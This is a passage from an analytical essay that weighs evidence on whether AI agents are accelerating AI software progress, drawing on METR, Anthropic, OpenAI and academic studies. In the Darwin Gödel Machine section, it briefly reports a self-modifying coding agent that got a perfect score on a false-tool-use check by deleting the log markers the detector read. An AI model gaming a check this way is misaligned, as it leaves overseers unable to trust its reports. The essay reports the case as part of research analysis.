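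| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon, Opus 4.8 | Horizon, GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The $2,500 estimate is probably too low. METR based it on interviews with two prolific contributors and on a language model's estimates of the work behind each record. One contributor also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking about and discussing ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that adds about 28 hours to each, compared with the average of 24 hours the two contributors reported for the records they described in detail. Including this extra time could therefore double the human cost and make the agents look better. Leaving out people's computing costs matters much less, since this contributor spent only about $3,000 on all 18 records.

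Even if an agent is better value than a person for the first $1,000, running it again brings smaller gains. METR compares the problem to picking apples, where agents quickly reach the low branches but a second run searches the same branches and finds less. The newer models' results kept improving as METR spent thousands of dollars, but each doubling of spending added roughly the same amount, so each further gain of the same size cost about twice as much as the last.

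METR concludes that autonomous agents have had a minimal effect on NanoGPT progress so far. The test may slightly understate what agents could add, because the starting code already included some improvements found by AI. METR also thinks its scaffold wasted money on experiments, though a cheaper one probably wouldn't have found much more. METR did not test people working with agents, which is how the four official AI records were set.

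### Anthropic's 52x

Anthropic's test seems to show far greater ability. The company gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an average speedup of about 3x for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52x for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

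Claude models can speed up one small training program 52-fold and another by only 1.5%, probably mostly because of differences in the starting code. People had already made the second program, the speedrun code, more than 30 times as fast before METR's agents worked on it. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that the 52x "should not be read as a real-world training speedup". We also can't convert the 52x into a compute-equivalent gain, because Anthropic measured running time and doesn't say how much of the improvement came from doing less arithmetic.

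The test is more useful for comparing models with each other. The code and the goal stay the same, so the rise from 3x to 52x is good evidence that Claude got much better at this kind of work within a year. The test is weaker evidence of how models compare with people, who might also go far beyond 4x if they had a month. Cunningham and colleagues find a similar pattern in recent company reports, where models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem but rarely solve complex debugging problems.

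Anthropic chose the goal and the checks and doesn't publish the cost of each attempt. The faster code is the answer to a test, and Anthropic doesn't claim to have used it for a production model.

### Prompts and scaffolds

AI systems can also search for better prompts. GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced in *GEPA* (2025), does this in four steps:

1. It runs a model on a few example tasks and records the reasoning, the tool outputs and any error messages.
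2. A language model reads this record, explains in words what went wrong, and rewrites the prompt.
3. GEPA tests the new prompt and keeps it if it does better.
4. It chooses a prompt to improve next from those that did best on at least one example, even if their average scores were lower.

The last step keeps the search from settling too early on one style of prompt. GEPA uses explanations of what went wrong, so it can learn more from each attempt than reinforcement learning can from a single score. Agrawal and colleagues compared it with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, on automatically scored tasks of their own choosing. GEPA scored up to 20 percentage points higher and needed up to 35 times fewer attempts. Prompts optimised for Qwen3-8B also helped GPT-4.1 mini, so the gains weren't all specific to one model.

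These experiments used fairly small models, and GRPO might have matched GEPA with more training. GEPA mainly automates work that people used to do by hand, which could be valuable for a company with hundreds of prompts to maintain.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) went further in *Darwin Gödel Machine* by having a coding agent change its own scaffold, while the language model's parameters stayed fixed. The first agent had only a command line and a simple file editor. In each round, the system picked an agent from its archive, looked at a task that agent had failed, and proposed a change, which the agent then made by editing its own code. After testing, the system added working versions to the archive, including some with lower scores, because a later change might build on them.

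After 80 rounds, the score had risen from 20% to 50% on tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose among them. One run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000. Zhang and colleagues designed the search and chose the benchmarks that defined improvement, while the system worked out how to improve.

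The 50% is less impressive because the best scaffold built by people scored 53.6% on the full benchmark with the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system seems to have started from a weak scaffold and caught up with good ones. Its final scaffold also raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19% to about 60%, and the score of OpenAI's o3-mini from 23% to 33%. But elaborate scaffolds now add little to the strongest models' scores on this benchmark, so the gain may not have lasted.

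In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop an agent from claiming to have run tools that it hadn't used, and measured this with markers in the agent's logs. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, which hid the problem from the detector without solving it. The researchers noticed by reading the code, but a larger search would produce more changes than people could easily read.

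### Whole research projects

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which AI agents designed and ran the experiments. The project addressed a question from AI safety research, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel.

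Each method was scored by the share of a performance gap that it closed. The gap was between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Anthropic reports that two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97%. If the gap ran from 60% to 80%, for example, the researchers would have brought the strong model to 64.6% and the agents would have brought it to 79.4%.

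The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute. Two people working normal hours for a week would have put in about 80 hours, which would cost $12,000 at METR's rate of $150 an hour. The costs were not very different, and the agents scored far better. But they had about ten times as many working hours, and we don't know what the researchers would have achieved in ten weeks.

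The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which seriously limits the method's practical use. A search with one setup and one score can find methods that work only under those conditions. Even a clean transfer would not necessarily have made models cheaper to train, because the project was about supervision. The result is better evidence that agents can carry out a research project with a clear score than that they have produced software progress.

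Research that lacks such a score is harder to evaluate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

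Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and the original authors might favour approaches similar to their own. Still, they could reject weak arguments or uninformative experiments that an automatic score might miss. Together, the two studies suggest that agents can already do much of the work of an AI research project, but are more successful when people define what a good result looks like.

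### From single gains to a yearly rate

People chose the goal and the score in all of these cases. The other details vary a lot, and many are missing.

| Case | Gain over the starting point or comparison | Reported cost | Larger or different models | Reported use in a production model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEvolve's kernel | 1% less training time | Days of experiments, price not given | Measured on Gemini itself | Yes |
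| Autoresearch on nanochat | 11% less training time | About two days of running | Worked on 24 layers after 12 | No |
| Four AI speedrun entries | About 5% in total, if average | Not disclosed | Not reported | No |
| METR's run with Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% less training time | Up to $10,000 | Not tested | No |
| Anthropic's training-code task | About 52x faster | Not published | Not tested | No |
| GEPA | Up to 20 points above reinforcement learning | Up to 35 times fewer attempts | Helped a second model | No |
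| Darwin Gödel Machine | From 20% to 50% on SWE-bench tasks | About $22,000 | Helped two other models | No |
| Anthropic's research agents | 97% of the gap, against 23% for people | About $18,000 | No clean transfer | No |

Only AlphaEvolve's kernel has a published effect on the training of a frontier model, so it is the best case to compare with the overall rate of software progress. Its 1% cut in training time is a gain of about 1.01x. If software improves 3x a year, progress from all sources produces a gain of that size every 3.3 days. At Ho's estimate of 10x a year, it takes 1.6 days. Because gains multiply, a year's progress would require about 110 independent 1% savings at 3x, and about 230 at 10x.

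A 1% saving on a training run that costs $100 million is worth $1 million, which is probably much more than the search cost. The comparison with the yearly rates is slightly uneven, because those rates measure the compute needed for a given capability and include better data, while AlphaEvolve reduced the time needed for the same arithmetic.

The autoresearch result looks much larger. At the speedrun's recent pace of about 1.9x a year, an 11% cut in training time would take more than two months, and the agent achieved one in about two days. But nanochat was a newer project that Karpathy had tuned largely by himself, so it had more easy improvements left than the speedrun, and the agent is unlikely to keep finding another 11% every two days.

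Adding up the published cases would not give a lower bound on AI's contribution. Some reported gains are noise or depend on a flaw in the scoring, and others disappear in larger models. Real gains may also overlap. Even without these problems, a gain may have come only slightly sooner because of AI, for example if an engineer would have written the same kernel a month later.

The sum would not be an upper bound either. Labs have commercial reasons to keep useful training methods secret, and few would write a paper about a saving of 0.3%. The published cases also mostly leave out improvements that people found with AI's help. If an agent codes and tests a researcher's idea in a day instead of two weeks, the researcher would normally get the credit, even if the lab would never have tried the idea without the agent.

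## Company figures and studies of researcher productivity

AI companies' figures on how their own staff work give some idea of how much AI helps people find improvements. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI have released data on code, experiments, staff opinions and the share of research that AI carries out. The companies chose what to release, and outsiders can check very little of it. Most of the figures also describe a single step of research, such as writing code, so they are much weaker evidence of how fast research as a whole is moving.

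### Lines of code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Anthropic counts only production lines that it can trace to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines were generated automatically rather than written by people. The company's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

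The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much more work gets done. If Claude wrote 80% of the code that engineers would otherwise have written themselves, the company would end up with the same amount of code. Redwood Research guessed in an October 2025 post that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code with very little value.

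Anthropic's second figure does measure the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The amount was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when Claude could work alone for longer. This timing makes AI the obvious explanation for the increase. But Anthropic says the 8x is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

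Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by May 2026, though not all agree. But quality may be a smaller problem than people using code for less important work when it takes less effort to produce. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic had long put off this kind of cleanup, so it probably valued them at much less than four years of an engineer's normal work.

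### How much faster people think they are

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI model. The median answer was about 4x. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude jobs like the 800 fixes. Anthropic still expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and METR's research shows that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

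The best-known evidence for this is a randomised trial that METR published in 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster, which shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI is saving them time. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it doesn't measure what current agents can do.

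METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools such as Claude Code and Codex, but the results were unreliable because developers were selective about which tasks they included. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the others. If the developer leaves out the tasks that AI speeds up, to avoid having to do some of them without AI, the trial will find no benefit. METR has since redesigned the study.

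Surveys don't have this problem, but they rely on people's own estimates. In a survey METR published in May 2026, participants' median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and 3 times as fast. METR had expected the speed estimate to be higher, which makes sense if people spend some of the time they save on tasks that weren't worth doing before. Asked the same question about different dates, participants estimated a gain in value of 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027.

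The answers were broadly consistent, but the respondents could all be too optimistic in the same way. The 1.3x estimate for March 2025 covers roughly the same period as the randomised trial, in which AI slowed developers down, although the two studies involved different people and tasks. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects that they had its earlier findings in mind, so some of the difference between groups may come from how sceptical people are rather than how much AI helps them.

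METR (2026) also reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and concluded that the survey Anthropic used provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and pointed to the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work.

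Some outsiders put the gain far below 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates, with low confidence, that AI made Anthropic's staff about 1.55x faster overall and about 1.75x faster at research engineering. It also expects that well-informed people at Anthropic would choose a number closer to 1.5x than to 4x. These estimates are compatible with Anthropic's August risk report, which described research as significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

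Anthropic staff's estimates of how much AI raises their productivity have kept rising. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal Slack polls, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

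Taken literally, 12x means doing a year's work in a month. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR estimates from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before.

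Readers can't fully check METR's assessment because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In his statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say exactly how much. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

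### From one step to the whole

Studies of software developers outside the labs show how a large gain in one step can shrink by the end of the process. A study of 802 developers by He and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied training environments) found a 2.09x increase in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that other people usually review before they go in. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. Before a release, someone still has to test the code, review it and decide whether users need it.

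Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, describes this effect. If a step takes a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose coding takes 40 hours of a 100-hour research project and becomes 5x faster. Coding then takes 8 hours and the other work still takes 60, so the project takes 68 hours and is about 1.5x faster. Even if coding took no time, the other work would still take 60 hours, and the speedup would be about 1.7x.

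The 60 hours include several different activities. The table divides them in a made-up but plausible way.

| Activity | Hours before AI | Coding 5x faster | Same, but review takes twice as long | Everything except waiting 5x faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing code | 40 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Reviewing code | 10 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Waiting for experiments | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Choosing what to try and interpreting results | 20 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
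| Total | 100 | 68 | 78 | 44 |
| Speedup | – | 1.5x | 1.3x | 2.3x |

Faster coding can slow down review, since there is more code to read and the person submitting it may not have thought through every line. Anthropic reports that human review has already become a bottleneck. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change at the company. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai incidents. That makes it useful, but it can't simply replace human reviewers.

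Researchers can do other work while they wait for experiments. If they always have another project to work on, only their own working hours limit how many projects they finish. In the example, those hours fall from 70 to 38 per project when coding becomes 5x faster, so each researcher could finish about 1.8 times as many projects, even though a single project is only 1.5x faster. The lab would then need enough computing power to run 1.8 times as many experiments. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but its available compute had also grown a lot, so AI agents may explain only part of the increase.

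This arithmetic makes Anthropic's 8x rise in code look strange. If each project needed the same amount of code as before, an engineer who finished 1.5 times as many projects would merge 1.5 times as much code. For the total to rise 8x, each project would have to contain more than five times as much code, unless engineers had also become much faster at everything else.

Thomas Kwa of METR argues that the extra code is a sign of a large productivity gain. Kwa (2026) assumes that the code is as good as it was before 2025 and no more verbose. Under standard economic assumptions, every model he tried then implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. For example, if output is proportional to code^0.4 × other work^0.6 and other work stays the same, eight times as much code raises output by a factor of 8^0.4, or about 2.3, even though each extra line adds less than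 the one before.

Kwa notes that others at METR disagree. The assumption about quality is weak, because people who can produce code with almost no effort have less reason to care whether each line is worth having. One reader of Kwa's note objected that easier coding lets a team test more product ideas, but the team finds good ones about as often as before. The figures from Demirer and colleagues also suggest a lower number. On a logarithmic scale, releases grew about a quarter as much as coding activity. If research results responded to code in the same way, an 8x increase in code would mean about 1.7x as much research. This is only a rough check, because software releases are a poor proxy for research results, but the estimate is closer to Redwood Research's 1.55x than to the 4x in Anthropic's poll.

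### Choosing what to try next

If AI could also choose good experiments, it would speed up a part of research that faster coding doesn't. Anthropic tested this with real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026, in which its researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction before later correcting course. It showed Claude models only the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

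Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026, or about 17 more of the 129 moments. Both models were tested on the same moments, so the increase is reasonable evidence that Claude's research judgement has improved.

This result isn't evidence that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a poor decision. Anthropic itself warns that the comparison isn't like-for-like. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, the model's suggestions would win about 42% of the time overall. They would win more than half the time only if researchers made poor decisions more than two thirds of the time. The judge was also a Claude model,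 which might favour suggestions that resemble its own.

### How much of the work Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL3 as AI doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and AL4 as AI doing most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" the work at AL4.

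By August, Claude led 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February. (Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March.) More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so roughly two thirds was at AL3, where Claude collaborates under close direction. Infobae reports that the people METR interviewed similarly described research as advancing mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions.

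To build the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. The index covers far more work than a poll of 130 people could, but its accuracy depends on how well Claude can judge its own role.

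The jump from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how quickly Claude's abilities changed. If many tasks were close to the boundary between AL3 and AL4 in February, a small improvement could have moved them all across it within a few months. Some tasks in the July records may have been done only because Claude made them easy, so they would raise Claude's share without replacing any human work. The index also measures who does the work, so it can't show how much sooner the work was finished. A person might let Claude lead a task that takes just as long as before, because this frees them to do something else.

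### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines such an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

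By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents still ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The ratio measures running time, so an hour an agent spends on a failed approach counts as much as a productive one. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

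The median researcher's daily use of agents would cost more than $600 at the prices customers pay, and a 90th-percentile researcher's would cost more than $7,000. METR assumed that human labour on the speedrun costs $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day. OpenAI pays less than its customers do for its own models, but it has to take the computing power from other uses, so these amounts suggest that researchers find the agents valuable. They don't show that the agents multiply research output several times over.

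OpenAI also classified what the agents were working on. In January they mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August their output had grown in every category, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning still made up very little of it. Researchers now post fewer requests for technical support in one of the main internal channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours because attendance fell. Waiting for a colleague to fix a broken experiment delays research, so AI help with these problems is a plausible example of AI speeding up a step other than coding.

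For tasks with a known outcome, OpenAI used another AI system to judge whether the agents had succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An intervention might be a single sentence or an hour of debugging, so this figure doesn't measure how much human time the agents saved.

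The writer Ramez Naam sees less progress in OpenAI's chart of these results. He reads it as showing that agents succeed 80% of the time only on real research tasks that would take a skilled person about 15 minutes or less, and that this time horizon has not clearly increased. Anthropic quotes a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's software tasks, though that figure is for a 50% success rate and a different company's model.

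Naam and OpenAI could both be right. If success on four-hour tasks rose from 30% to 50% while success on 15-minute tasks stayed at 80%, agents would have improved a lot without any change in the 80% horizon. The tasks may also have changed, because researchers give agents harder problems as they get better, and two tasks that would each take a person an hour can differ greatly in how much judgement they need. A flat horizon on real work is therefore weaker evidence of stagnation than a flat horizon on a fixed benchmark would be. But it is good evidence that even when agents have a long horizon on a benchmark, researchers can't hand them tasks of that length without checking on them.

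### If most progress is incremental

One objection to these figures is that people still decide what to work on, which is the most important part of research. Anthropic replies that AI research rarely depends on sudden insight. Ideas as important as the Transformer or mixture-of-experts networks arrive years apart, and in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic says that Claude is now very good at this kind of work, and that even if it never develops good research judgement, people could spend most of their time on the small part of the work that sets the direction and leave the rest to Claude.

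Past software progress gives this argument mixed support. In the NanoGPT speedrun, shallow and moderate changes account for nearly nine tenths of the total speedup, measured on a logarithmic scale. But in the estimates by Gundlach and colleagues for 2012 to 2023, the Transformer and the rebalancing of model size and data account for almost the same share of a much larger gain. Anthropic's argument is therefore more convincing for the next year or two than for the next decade, when another change as large as the Transformer could matter more than all the small fixes.

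The possible speedup also depends heavily on how much time the remaining human work takes. Anthropic supposes that setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If it is 5% and everything else becomes instantaneous, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 20x. If it is 20%, as in the table above, the limit is 5x. The share could grow as AI produces more options to choose between. Anthropic says its staff now have far more new ideas, tools and initiatives than they can pursue.

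Incremental work also takes time, because each fix needs a test. Anthropic writes that large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a lab can run and how quickly it gets results. If an experiment takes a week to run, an agent that writes the code in five minutes instead of a day still has to wait a week for the results.

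## Tests for a change in the pace of progress

If AI is already speeding up software progress, models should be improving faster than growth in compute can explain. Researchers can look for this in capability scores without knowing how the labs work. In the equation Ho and colleagues fitted, each doubling of training compute adds the same number of points to a model's capability, and software adds points on top. If compute and software both grow steadily, capability rises in a straight line over time, and the line bends upward if either speeds up.

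### Two trends that bent in 2024

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of 90%. Epoch had to extend the index back to December 2021 to make this comparison, and warns that the values before 2023 are very uncertain. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen steadily by about 14 points a year. Epoch fixes the score of GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150 points, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, a rise of about 15 points a year. The pace therefore increased once and then stayed level until at least September 2026.

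METR's time horizon is the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. No single test suits both GPT-2 and a current model, so METR combined three sets of tasks. The tasks range from single steps that take a person a few seconds to research problems that take an expert eight hours, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. The trend in time horizons depends a lot on the years included.

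| Data | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3x |
| Since 2023 | 129 days | 7x |
| Since 2024, as of January 2026 | 89 days | 17x |
| Later readings | About 4 months | 8x |

Epoch dates the break in this series to October 2024 and estimates a 40% acceleration, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. A drop from seven months to 89 days would mean that the pace more than doubled. Both series sped up in 2024, but the size of the change in METR's is poorly known.

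METR's original tasks also became too easy to measure further progress. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in spring 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is an update that uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Exponential growth is a steady pace on this measure, so the result is better evidence against a slowdown than for an acceleration.

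### AI coding help came too late

Claude Code appeared ten months after the April 2024 break, and the amount of code Anthropic's engineers merged was flat until the end of 2024. In a forum comment, Popst puts the gap at 18 months or more, because he doubts that AI sped up any lab researcher before models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex. Developers also need months to build a model, so the models released around the break came from even earlier work.

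This argument is strong against coding agents as the cause of the 2024 break but weaker against other kinds of AI help, since language models were already rating and writing training data by then. However, nobody has shown that this help grew suddenly enough to nearly double the pace of progress.

Reasoning models fit the timing better, even though OpenAI previewed o1 five months after the break. A fitted line that has to be continuous turns a sudden jump into an earlier bend. Suppose the index was rising by 8 points a year, jumped by 3 points in September 2024, and then rose by 15 points a year. The later line, extended backwards, meets the earlier one 3 / (15 − 8) years, or about five months, before the jump, which puts the bend in April.

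Epoch AI also compared several candidate curves on four measures by checking how well each curve predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and a score built from mathematics benchmarks. A pair of separate straight lines did best on all three. A feedback loop in which better AI keeps speeding up research should look more like a curve that keeps getting steeper, and Epoch had included such a curve among the candidates.

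### Reinforcement learning, compute and benchmarks

If reinforcement learning caused the 2024 acceleration, the faster pace may be temporary. Popst argues that labs were scaling up an expensive method from a very low starting point and can't keep doing so for long. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 update, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. The index had shown no such slowdown by September 2026.

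Extra compute can easily produce one unusually good model, but it is much harder for it to keep the index rising twice as fast. Suppose the index rises 15 points a year, half from 5x annual growth in compute and half from software. If software kept adding 7.5 points a year, compute would have to add 22.5, three times as much as before, to raise the total to 30. Compute would then have to grow by 5 × 5 × 5, or 125x, every year.

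The scores may also exaggerate an acceleration. The forum post *General capability* compares the Epoch index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same gain in ability as going from 115 to 130. Epoch's modelling assumptions determine what counts as an equal step, so they affect whether a trend looks straight or bent. Benchmarks also aren't independent of the models, because developers train models on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain, and researchers write new benchmarks with current models in mind.

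In METR's November update, models did less well on tasks that need judgement than on coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Most benchmarks consist of the easily checked tasks that suit reinforcement learning, so the pace of progress on them could double with a much smaller change in the judgement that research needs.

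### An effect too small to see

AI could still be making a fairly large contribution that these tests would miss. Suppose software progress runs at 3x a year without AI, and AI raises its logarithmic growth rate by 40%. The new rate is 3^1.4, or about 4.7x a year. Both rates fall within the 95% interval of the 2024 estimate from past models, which runs from 1.8x to 6.3x.

The effect on capability scores is smaller still, because AI speeds up only the software part. With training compute growing 5x a year, effective compute grows 15x a year without AI's help and about 23x with it, which is only 16% faster on a logarithmic scale. If the index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, it would gain about 17.4 points a year instead of 15.

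After a year, the best model would score 2.4 points higher than it otherwise would. Epoch's uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro is wider than that, running from 151.5 to 158.4. Several models together would give a more precise trend line than one, but a lab releases only a few frontier models a year, and any of them might have had an unusually large training run.

Ho and colleagues tested for accelerations with a single breakpoint, and say that real accelerations might be more continuous and need other methods to detect. AI assistance probably grew gradually as tools improved, so a test for one sudden change could easily miss its effect.

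### A steeper line at Anthropic

The evidence for a second acceleration comes mainly from Anthropic, which has its own version of the Epoch index. In its November assessment, METR fitted a line to the scores of Anthropic's released and internal models. Globaia, a site that charts AI trends, gives the slopes as about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 since. METR estimates that the later slope is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

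| Estimate of the acceleration | Size |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) |
| The same trend with other labs' models added | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2x (1.3x to 3x plausible) |
| AI's part alone, according to the AI Futures Project | About 1.7x |

The steeper line begins in October 2025, when coding agents were in wide use, so this time the timing is consistent with AI assistance. METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gets its 1.7x by applying this 80% to the twofold pace (2^0.8 is about 1.7).

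The 1.4x figure is hard to reconcile with the larger estimates. METR says it is closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025, because part of Anthropic's steep rise would then have been catching up. But the figure would be too low, in METR's view, if other labs had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, because that would have inflated the early scores. METR also warned, according to Infobae, that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

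A total's growth can speed up even when the growth of its parts does not, as AI revenue shows. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8x in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic about 10x. The combined rate rose largely because Anthropic became a larger share of the total.

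Todd wrote this soon after the release of Mythos Preview, which represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index. He thought the most plausible explanations were chance, including some catching up, and an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times as large. He thought the effect of AI assistance was too small to explain the jump. He estimated that making researchers 1.6x as productive speeds up progress only about 1.2x, since progress also needs compute. METR's later finding makes chance and a large training run less plausible explanations, because it covers more models and rules out faster compute growth.

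Still, a line 1.9x steeper implies much faster software progress. In the earlier example, compute grows 5x a year and software 3x, so effective compute grows 15x. If the index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the steeper line means effective compute now grows by 15^1.9, or about 170x a year. With compute still growing 5x, software would have to improve about 34x a year. I find it easier to believe that part of the steeper line reflects what Anthropic's index measures, but the company's redactions make this impossible to check.

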